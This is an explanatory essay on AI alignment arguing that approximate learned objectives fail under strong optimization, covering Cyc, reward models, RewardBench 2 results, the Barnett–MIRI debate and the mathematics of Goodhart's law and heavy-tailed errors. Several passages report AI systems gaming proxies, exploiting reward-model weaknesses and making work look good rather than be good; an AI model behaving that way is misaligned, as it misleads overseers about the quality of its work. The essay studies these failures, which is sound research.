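# Why approximate values fail under optimization when approximate world knowledge seems not to

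## What is the claimed difference between approximate facts and approximate values?

An AI system that acts in the world needs knowledge of how the world works and a target to act toward. Engineers now usually get both from machine learning, so both are approximate, meaning that they are right in most cases but wrong in some that nobody has identified. Approximate knowledge has turned out to be very useful. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have long worried that an approximate target won't be, because a capable system will search for whatever best meets the target and may arrive at something nobody wanted. Those who share this worry disagree about the cause. Human values may just be harder to learn than facts. Or a model of values could be as accurate as a model of facts and still be more dangerous because of how a system uses it.

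### From hand-written rules to learned common sense

In the 1980s a computer program diagnosed Douglas Lenat's Chevrolet with measles. Lenat, a computer scientist, loved telling the story because it showed how little common sense programs had at the time, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). To remedy this, he began Cyc in 1984, a project to write common sense down in formal logic, rule by rule.

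Common-sense knowledge was also approximate when people wrote it by hand for Cyc. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how staff picked random passages of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in. For example, readers of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was wet know that the wet head is the horse's, so Cyc needed the rules that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then widened each rule as far as they could while keeping it true by default ("animals have heads"). With enough such rules, Cyc could conclude that a parent watching a daughter's first step is very probably smiling, because people love their children, a loved one's accomplishment makes them happy, and happy people smile. The conclusion isn't certain because nearly every rule has exceptions, and Lenat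 and Marcus concede that even logic can lead to an error when the chain is long and each step is only usually true.

Cyc took 2,000 person-years to build and grew to tens of millions of rules. Lenat had predicted that once it had enough rules, it would learn by reading on its own. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) estimates that the project cost $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough never came. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was at last becoming a commercial product, when hand-coded rules already looked old-fashioned beside machine learning.

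Learning from text took over. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this pre-training as the stage at which the model acquires world knowledge. Nobody has to write a rule about barns. The knowledge had gaps, though. Lenat and Marcus report that in 2023 ChatGPT told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Because of errors like this, they wanted to combine language models with a system like Cyc. Most users didn't wait for that, since a model that is usually right is useful and a reader can ignore an occasional absurd answer.

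Learning from examples had succeeded where decades of rule-writing had stalled, which raised the hope that values could be learned from examples of human choices. Nobody can write down in full what people want, just as Lenat's staff could not write down everything people know. But people recognize what they want when they see it, and Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

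### The basic terms

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what is true or what will follow from an action. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses a narrower definition suited to planning, in which a world model is any approximation of the environment's transition function. This function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. The everyday facts in a language model count as a world model in the broader sense.

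The *true objective* is what the designers or users of a system actually want. The *proxy objective* is the measurable or learned stand-in they give the system, since the true one isn't available in a form a computer can score. The two can diverge in ordinary use, for example when the proxy is how good an output looks. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that the AI systems of the time seem to be getting better at making their outputs look good faster than at making them good, especially where checking is hard.

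A *policy* is the rule or network that chooses an action or output in a given situation. In *reinforcement learning*, a policy tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more likely. When actions have delayed effects, training aims to maximize the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer. Training needs a reward for each answer, but people can't score millions of answers by hand.

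Developers train a *reward model*, a proxy objective learned from human judgments. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person preferred the second. The record doesn't include a reason, so the choice could reflect a preference for accuracy, caution, or length.

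The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The chance that a person picks A is e raised to A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%.

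During fitting, the choices are known and the scores are not, so training adjusts the scoring network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula, on average over the recorded pairs. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing, and a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. Fitting reduces *average error*, which is how wrong the model is on typical cases like those in its training data. It puts no comparable pressure on *worst-case error*, which is how wrong the model is on the case where it is most wrong, because that case may be unlike anything people compared.

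Developers commonly build a reward model from a pre-trained language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore starts with the same learned common sense as the chatbot. It is also, in a small way, a world model, because it predicts a fact, namely which of two answers a person would choose. It becomes an objective only when somebody trains a policy to score well on it.

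### Answering questions and being searched

Suppose a canteen manager has a model, trained on years of diners' comments, that predicts how much people will enjoy a dish. At first the manager asks it about dishes that come from cookbooks, suppliers and whatever is in season, such as whether guests will like lentil soup or would rather have the fish. The choice of dishes doesn't depend on where the model is wrong, and when it is wrong, some food is wasted.

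The manager then lets the model choose the menu. A program goes through every dish it can assemble from the storeroom, has the model rate each one, and serves the dish with the highest rating. The comments had shown that people like food a little sweeter, saltier and crisper. No comment described a dish made almost entirely of sugar and frying fat, because no cook had served one. The model extends the pattern it learned and gives such a dish the highest rating, so the program serves it.

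The model has the same errors in both uses, but they affect which dishes come up only in the second, where a dish the model overrates is more likely to be chosen. The proxy objective can also differ from the true one even when the model predicts enjoyment perfectly, because enjoyment leaves out health, cost and the wish not to eat the same thing every day.

The first use is also safe only while the people asking aren't hunting for mistakes. Lenat and Marcus mention adversarial attacks on language models, in which an attacker constructs inputs that trip the system but would fool no human. Like the menu program, such an attacker finds inputs that the system gets wrong, but does so from outside the system.

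*Optimization pressure* is how hard a system searches for high scores. Two measures of it are the number of options compared and how far training has moved a policy from its starting point. In chatbot training, that distance is usually measured with KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Liu and colleagues explain that developers subtract a penalty based on KL divergence from the reward, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses rather than improve.

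### The claim at full strength

The claim is that a world model with a small average error is good enough to use, because its mistakes turn up in use about as rarely as they did in testing. A proxy objective with the same average error fails under strong optimization, because the search settles where the proxy most overrates the result. More accuracy delays this failure, but only near-exactness prevents it. On this view, the failure has nothing to do with how difficult values are to learn.

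The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives the general argument in *Optimization Amplifies*. One of his examples uses random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. If you pick the number furthest from 0.499 out of ten, it will lie near 0 or near 1, with roughly even chances. Picking the number furthest from 0.501 would give almost the same result. But if you search a vast number of them, the first rule almost certainly picks a number next to 1, and the second almost certainly picks one next to 0. An error of 0.002 in the target makes no visible difference to a weak search but sends a strong search to the opposite end of the range. Garrabrant concludes that an approximately correct answer is enough without strong optimization, but that strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision even to end up approximately right.

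The example proves less than it seems to, because a very different outcome has almost the same value. Someone who wanted the number furthest from 0.499 and got one next to 0 would have a distance of about 0.499 instead of 0.501. The claim holds only if the outcome is also terrible where the proxy is wrong.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about alignment, the pessimist Doomimir supplies that premise. He holds that any function found by trial-and-error training will have "weird squiggles", odd errors on inputs that look ordinary to the machine and wrong to us, and that these are fatal once a powerful AI optimizes over them. The optimist, Simplicia, answers that this is an empirical claim about how brittle learned functions are, and that the evidence doesn't all support him. She seems right at least that the claim is empirical. Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a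 target stops being a good measure) and the optimizer's curse (the option with the best estimate tends to be overestimated) explain why search favors errors, but one has to measure how large those errors are in a real learned model. Experiments on overoptimization do this by tracking when the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

Joar Skalse and colleagues take a position closer to Doomimir's in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). They conclude that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize, and that learned reward functions may be better seen as aids to training than as specifications to maximize. They also call their definitions conservative and leave open whether an imperfect proxy might be approximately safe, or safe under limited optimization.

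### Two rival explanations

The claim has to pass two tests. The first is to rule out a simpler explanation, that values are harder to learn than facts. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, and the earlier example of the president of South Africa shows how little a single choice reveals. If reward models fail only because they are less accurate than world models, error tolerance doesn't explain the failure, and better data would fix it. A failure supports the claim only if it persists when the reward model is as accurate as the world model used alongside it.

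The second test raises a more fundamental problem, because Garrabrant's argument isn't specific to values. It applies to anything a system searches, and systems routinely search world models. *More accurate models can be worse* describes the common design, in which one part of an agent learns to predict the world and another uses those predictions to choose actions that achieve the goal. The agent can then choose an action because the world model is wrong about it, a failure known as *model exploitation*. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) found that planning with a flawed world model can fail catastrophically even when the reward function is perfect. *World Models Dream of Success* (October 2026) introduced the term "failure-insensitive" for robot world models whose predictions don't distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. A planner that relies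 on such a model has little basis for avoiding the actions that fail.

A single accuracy figure for a world model reveals very little about whether the model will rank actions correctly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a two-step task in which a model with an arbitrarily small error ranks the worse first action above the better one. As with Garrabrant's numbers, the resulting loss is also tiny, because it shrinks with the error. The paper also describes a model whose predictions of what happens next are as wrong as possible but whose ranking of actions is still exact.

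How much error an agent can tolerate in its world model also seems to depend on how far ahead it must act. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent able to reach long-horizon goals, even if it usually fails, must have learned a highly accurate world model. Its theorem gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. The familiar view that approximate facts are good enough comes mostly from short exchanges in which somebody asks a question, the model answers, and a person decides what to do.

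If world models fail under search as readily as reward models do, what matters is whether a model is used to answer questions or searched, rather than whether it represents facts or values. The difference between facts and values would then matter only if there were some further asymmetry between them, for example if acting on a false belief tends to produce evidence against it while acting on a wrong objective does not.

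## Are human values harder to learn than common sense?

If reward models fail because values are hard to learn, they should make more mistakes about what people want than about ordinary facts, even without any optimization. One way to check is to ask the same models both kinds of question and count the errors.

### Scores on facts and on values

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions that users had typed into chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The benchmark has six parts. The table gives results for the top-scoring reward model and for two general-purpose language models used as judges.

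| Part | What the reward model must recognize | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | the answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | the answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Math | the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | the right reaction to a request that may be harmful | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
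| Focus | the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | that several answers are equally right | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |

All 21 models in the paper's list of top performers scored higher on safety, the part closest to a moral judgment, than on factuality, the part closest to everyday knowledge. The gaps ranged from 4 to 24 points. If values were harder to learn, one would expect the safety scores to be lower.

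The comparison is weaker than it looks. Each safety question sets one refusal against three answers that comply, so a reward model that simply preferred refusals would score well. Malik and colleagues also kept the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. They made some of the wrong answers in the factuality part by instructing a language model to insert subtle errors, so those questions are deliberately hard. The scores still make it difficult to maintain that values are obviously harder to learn than facts, at least in clear cases, but they don't show that values are easier.

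There is also reason to expect that AI can learn the clear cases of human values. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview, argues that deep learning can generally instill a behavior better when more data demonstrates it. An enormous amount of text shows people acting on human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent AI pessimist, said in the interview that he wouldn't call it difficult to align an AI with "our basic notions of morality". His example of a difficult task was copying a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world as a side effect. The reply points out that there are virtually no examples of anyone copying a strawberry. So the two sides disagree much less about everyday morality than one might think.

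### Why disagreement limits the score

Malik and colleagues mostly tested correctness. Other tests use recorded human choices, and even a perfect reward model gets many of those wrong. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned a standard test set, then measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the answer a person chose received the higher score. The cleaning matters because a recorded choice can be a misclick or reflect one person's taste.

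Suppose that 80% of the canteen's diners prefer the fish to the lentil soup, and that the test records the choice of one diner picked at random. A model that knows the exact split can do no better than to say "fish", and it will be right 80% of the time. Two diners picked at random agree with each other even less often:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The model therefore matches a diner's answers more often than another diner does, but it still gets one question in five wrong, even though it has nothing left to learn about what diners in general prefer.

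A real test has many questions, some with near-unanimous answers and others close to a coin flip. If two random annotators agree on a share a of the questions, the best accuracy any model can reach from the questions alone lies in this range:

a ≤ best accuracy ≤ [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

With 68% agreement, the ceiling on a model's score is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if every question splits people four to one, and 68% if people are unanimous on 36% of the questions and evenly split on the rest. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine where in that range the ceiling lies, so the difference between that rate and a model's score isn't a reliable measure of what the model doesn't know.

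Results from the first version of the benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), hint at such a ceiling. *RewardBench* gave older preference test sets half the weight of its other categories, partly because of noise. Two reward models scored 94.7 and 73.9 on reasoning, but 74.6 and 74.3 on the older preference sets. We would expect this pattern if noisy labels capped scores near 75, though two models are weak evidence.

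Almost everyone agrees that horses have heads and barns don't, so the highest achievable score on a common-sense test can be close to 100%. People disagree more about preferences, so a reward model that scores 75% on recorded preferences may have learned as much of what there is to learn as a language model that scores 95% on common sense. The raw gap between such scores is very weak evidence about which subject is harder.

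One remaining difference is where the labels come from. Malik and colleagues labeled answers with short programs that can check, for example, whether an answer avoids the letter u, but nobody has a program that checks whether an outcome is good. Labels for values come from people or from rules that people wrote, so they are only as reliable as people's judgment, which may not be very reliable for unfamiliar outcomes.

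### Barnett's argument

A long dispute began in 2023 over what language models know about values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship language model, was evidence against what Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger had said about how hard values would be to specify.

Two old illustrations from Yudkowsky and Soares made learning human values sound very hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, because the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other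 things he cares about.

Barnett thought MIRI had expected *value identification* to be hard. He describes this as producing an explicit function that anyone can consult about the value of an outcome, and whose outputs match the judgments of ordinary people. He said several times that he was not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. An AI might understand people perfectly but lie about it or keep silent, and then it would not provide such a function. GPT-4 seemed to him well on the way to being one, since it usually gives a sensible answer in plain English when asked whether an outcome is good. He expected its successors to do this about as reliably as humans, and offered to bet on it. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is easy.

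He also guessed that MIRI had expected otherwise because its researchers thought computers would understand language only shortly before they matched humans in general capability, too late for that understanding to help. In 2010 someone wrote to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky liked the line enough to want to remember it. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect the language abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early.

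A year later Barnett restated the point more simply. People who worried about AI around 2015 imagined a system that would pursue a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme. He considered that worry misguided as a description of current language models, because they mostly do what their users mean. He seems right about the worry that AI would take instructions too literally, but his argument is less convincing about flawed goals in general. The systems in the Redwood Research essay seem to improve faster at making work look good than at doing it. They interpret the request correctly, yet they do what training rewarded, which was a stand-in for good work.

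### What Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares replied

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He argued that getting something into an AI's predictive model is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the AI's preferences is not. The complexity of human wishes matters, he said, because the method for shaping preferences is already unreliable, and a complicated target makes it more dangerous. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would need them if it could work but doesn't fail for lack of them. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

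Bensinger asked what the new ability was good for. A programmer can now write a very short instruction that amounts to "ask GPT what is good", but Bensinger pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Other participants objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model built into the system could share everything the system knows and judge every step. Those are real advantages, but they don't make the judge more accurate. A judge as good as a person is still wrong about some outcomes, and a system that consults it millions of times will come across them.

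Bensinger also read the cauldron story differently, as an example about strong optimization. In his reading, the story doesn't assume that the broom misunderstands the words "fill" and "cauldron". He wrote that the difficulty is to define a ranking of possible states of the world such that *maximizing* it fills the cauldron and does no serious damage. A broom that makes a reasonable effort and then stops needs much less than that.

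Soares quoted the summary of his earlier paper on value learning, which warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

Soares and Barnett then discussed how good the function has to be. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for". Soares answered that ordinary people can't do this, at least not directly and not in a form that could be given to a superintelligent optimizer. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by describing a procedure for working out what is worth wanting. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people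 would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Barnett thinks that requiring judgment much better than a human's is unreasonable, and that MIRI had not set that standard. In his essay on wishes, Yudkowsky refers to the judgments "you would make", and he has said elsewhere that he isn't asking for perfection, only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

Barnett seems at least half right about the history. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and in connecting the optimizer to the result correctly, and he was worried about both. Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to actually pursue the objective its developers chose. But Soares's summary shows that, well before GPT-4, MIRI had distinguished between understanding values and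 acting on them.

Neither side of the historical dispute denies that an AI can learn to predict what people value. Soares makes the claim about error tolerance, that a function good enough to consult may not be good enough to optimize. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view of what the hard part was, similarly thinks that current language models do care about our preferences, but doubts whether the caring would survive much more optimization pressure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that the concern has force but argues that developers don't have to build systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard.

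### Predicting, deciding and caring

Someone can predict what people value without caring about it. A fraudster, for example, may know exactly what his victims love and fear and use that knowledge against them. "Learning human values" can mean predicting a person's judgment, deciding what is right when people disagree, or caring about the answer. An AI could do the first without the other two.

Predicting people's judgments is part of common sense. Cyc's conclusion about the smiling parent depended on a rule that people love their children. That rule describes what people value, and Lenat's staff entered it as a fact like any other.

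Predicting people's preferences isn't enough to settle disagreements between them. A canteen manager who knows that 80% of diners prefer the fish must still decide whether to serve it every day, alternate, or give extra weight to the few people whom fish makes ill. That decision requires a rule for combining preferences, which the manager can't get by collecting more comments from diners. A standard reward model combines preferences by fitting a single score for each answer to everybody's choices at once, without anyone having argued for that rule. People disagree about facts too, but they can often say what observation would settle the matter, and everyday common sense rarely depends on the cases where they can't. This is the strongest argument that values are harder to learn than common sense. But disagreement doesn't explain why a canteen would end up serving sugar and frying fat, which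 none of its diners wanted.

Being moved by what people value has no counterpart in common sense. Knowing that ice is slippery is useful to an agent whatever it wants, whereas knowing what people value guides its actions only if it has some reason to act on it. A better world model doesn't supply the reason. One participant in the discussion observed that as a system's world model improves, every goal becomes easier to express in terms of it, including the goals nobody wants. The outcome of training then depends on whether the intended goal is simpler than the other goals that would have earned the same rewards. (Bensinger adds that reality corrects false beliefs and leaves wrong preferences alone, which is a separate argument.)

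Several people doubted that the line between predicting and caring is so clear in a language model. GPT-4 produces a helpful answer by predicting one, so predicting what people want and doing it look nearly the same. One of them asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts our preferences. A skeptic in the same thread replied that when a user asks for a dangerous recipe, the first word of the answer mostly determines whether the model refuses or complies, so whatever motivates the choice must fit into a single pass through the network, along with everything needed to understand the request. He doubted that anything so simple deserves to be called a motivational system. Behavior alone can't show whether a model cares or only predicts, because both kinds of model can give the same answer.

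### The same knowledge in two uses

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 appear in the *RewardBench 2* ranking beside networks that developers trained only to score answers. Malik and colleagues simply prompted them to pick the best of four answers or to rate each one. The same network can answer a user's question about when a battle took place and also supply the score that another system is set to maximize. Its mistakes are the same in both uses, as with the canteen's model.

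A model of what people value is a kind of world knowledge. It may be more or less accurate than other world knowledge, and it is probably less accurate on contested questions. But if two pieces of knowledge are equally accurate and errors are tolerable in only one of them, the difference must come from how a system uses them.

Barnett's proposal runs into this difficulty. He notes that one could hypothetically connect a function that evaluates outcomes to a general-purpose maximizer. His evidence that GPT-4 is close to being such a function comes from people asking it about outcomes they had already thought of, but a maximizer, like the canteen's menu program, would use it to evaluate outcomes that nobody had considered.

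Accuracy on the first kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains why for reward models. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training the reward model scores whatever the current policy produces. If those answers differ a lot from the benchmark's, benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to the reward model's accuracy in training.

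Malik and colleagues tested how well their scores for reward models predict results when the models are used. The scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n sampling, where a system draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model rates highest. They were less reliable for reinforcement learning, which can move a policy far from where it began. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a significantly worse chatbot if the reward model and the policy it was training came from different families of language models.

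## Why does choosing the highest-scoring option select for errors?

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of search, keeps whichever of n options a proxy scores highest. The winner usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the proxy overrates it. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the proxy has no general tendency to overrate options. This overestimate alone does little harm. Serious harm depends on how large the rare errors are and which options they affect.

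### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Suppose a company pays analysts to estimate what several investments are worth, then chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, the company should expect the chosen investment to be worth less than its estimate, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

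In their simplest example, three investments are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and with ten investments it averages 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this happens in general. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

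estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest estimate. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error on the right averages zero. The difference on the left, which is the disappointment, is never smaller than that error, so its average must be zero or more.

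The disappointment is smaller when the options differ a lot in value. If the three investments are worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best one 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.21. (In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected the original paper's figures of 0.22 and 0.05, which they attributed to a mistake in their simulation.) Errors shared by all the options also do less damage. Analysts who compare several ways to develop one oil field may overestimate how much oil it contains, but this raises their estimate for every plan and may not change the ranking.

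The optimizer's curse applies to facts as well as values, since these analysts were predicting how much an investment would earn. It is also fairly mild. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

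Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. According to Garrabrant's *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky's definition is that "neutrally optimizing" a proxy score U for the true value V seeks out options that the proxy overrates, meaning their U is higher than their V. The optimizing is neutral in that the system only has to look for high scores and needs no wish to exploit mistakes. But the definition doesn't specify how bad the overrated options are, and one kind of proxy limits the damage however hard a system searches.

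### When an approximate proxy is safe

Suppose that U and V never differ by more than ε on any option the search can reach. Let c be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

V(c) ≥ U(c) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The true value of the chosen option, c, is at most ε below its score. That score is at least as high as the score of the best option, b, which is at most ε below b's true value. So c is at most 2ε worse than b. If the canteen's model rates dishes out of ten and is never wrong by more than half a point, the program will serve a dish at most one point worse than the best one.

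The bound doesn't depend on the number of options, so it holds for a search through ten dishes or ten billion. An approximate objective can therefore withstand unlimited optimization, provided that its error is small for every option, not just for most of them.

By the same reasoning, the loss is at most the amount by which the proxy overrates the chosen option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Errors on the other options matter only if they change which option scores highest. For example, a proxy could rate every mediocre dish far too low and still give the best dish the highest score.

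### Why training doesn't provide this guarantee

The bound requires a limit on the worst-case error, but training reduces the average error, which weights each option by how often it occurs in the data. If the average error is δ, an option that makes up a fraction p of the data can have an error as large as δ/p. With an average error of 0.01, the proxy can be wrong by 10 on an option that occurs once in a thousand cases and by 10,000 on one that occurs once in a million. The average sets no limit on the error for an option that never occurs in the data.

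More testing on typical cases helps less than one might expect. If one option in a thousand has a serious flaw, a test of 500 randomly chosen options has a 61% chance of missing it. A search through thousands of options will probably include a flawed one, and will choose it if the flaw gives it a very high score.

### A noisy proxy and a nearly perfect one

Two made-up proxies show how misleading average error can be. The first is a noisy proxy whose score for each option is the option's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution.

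The second proxy scores 999 of every 1,000 options exactly right, and the values of those options again follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining option is worth −5 but scores 6, which an ordinary option reaches about once in a billion draws.

The second proxy looks far better on typical cases. Its average error is 0.011, compared with 0.80 for the noisy one, and its scores correlate with true value at 0.94, compared with 0.71. The table shows the expected average result of best-of-n sampling with each proxy, assuming independent draws.

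| Options drawn | Noisy proxy: winning score | Noisy proxy: true value | Nearly perfect proxy: winning score | Nearly perfect proxy: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4.99 | −1.97 |

With the noisy proxy, value and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of a high score on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3, whereas choosing by true value would give 3.24. The chosen option is still better than about 99% of the others, and searching more options keeps improving the result.

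The nearly perfect proxy is the better choice for up to 100 options. As the search grows, however, so does the chance that it includes the flawed option. The chance is 1% with ten draws, 9.5% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand. The expected true value with 1,000 draws is therefore

0.37 × 3.24 + 0.63 × (−5) ≈ −2.0

The expected true value of the highest-scoring option peaks at around 50 draws and falls below zero at around 470, after which picking an option at random would be better. The expected score rises the whole time, so anyone who watches only the score would see steady progress.

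If the flaw were ten times rarer, the search could be roughly ten times larger before the same failure occurred. This fits the claim that greater accuracy only delays failure. But the noisy proxy is much less accurate and never fails, so an objective doesn't have to be nearly exact to work under strong optimization. The noisy proxy doesn't satisfy the 2ε bound for any ε, because a normal distribution has no largest error, so the bound is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

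### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the part far from the average, where the extreme values are. In a light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. Fewer than 1% of the draws from a normal distribution that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are 5 or more above it. In a heavy tail, such as that of a power law, extreme values become rarer much more slowly. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by the same factor, however large the error already is.

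Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa use this distinction in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They treat the score as the sum of the true value and an independent error. If both have light tails, a very high score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error. If both have heavy tails, one of the two is more likely to be extreme and the other ordinary. When the error has the heavier tail, the extreme one is nearly always the error.

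In that last case, a little selection on the score improves the true value, but with a lot of selection, the chosen options end up no better on average than options picked at random. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof requires the error's tail to be heavier than the value's by a sufficient margin. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than that of an exponential distribution, and there is no upper limit to how good an option can be, the expected true value keeps growing as selection gets stronger.

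In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach similar conclusions by asking whether score and value remain correlated among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, the correlation disappears extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a true value between 0 and 1, further selection eventually stops improving the true value but does not reduce it. With power-law errors, the correlation can become negative, so that among the top options, those with higher scores tend to be worse.

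The negative correlation can arise when errors follow a power law. Suppose that only options scoring at least 10 get through and that true values lie between 0 and 1. A worthless option then needs an error of at least 10 to get through, while an option with the maximum true value needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold also exceed it by more on average. For one such power law, the worthless options that get through score about 13.3 on average, while those with the maximum true value score about 13.0.

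El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for errors like these. If a proxy's correlation with the true objective is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Most people who design measures would be pleased with a correlation of 0.9, so the rule is alarming if heavy-tailed errors are common. But the rule isn't universal. In one of their examples, true value also has a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the error, and harm appears only when selecting about one option in four million.

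In a search of a thousand options, the nearly perfect proxy in the table behaves much as if its error had a heavy tail, because its rare errors are far larger than the differences in value between ordinary options. Strictly, the tail isn't heavy, because the error is never more than 11. Thomas and Kwa show that selection is never worse than picking at random if error and value are independent. The nearly perfect proxy does much worse than random because its error depends on value, and it overrates only terrible options. If the overrated options were worth zero on average, a very large search would only bring the expected value back down to zero.

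So it matters which options have the errors, as well as how large the errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same spread at every level of true value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value of the chosen option falls without limit. Measuring the average error and the average spread would not reveal this problem.

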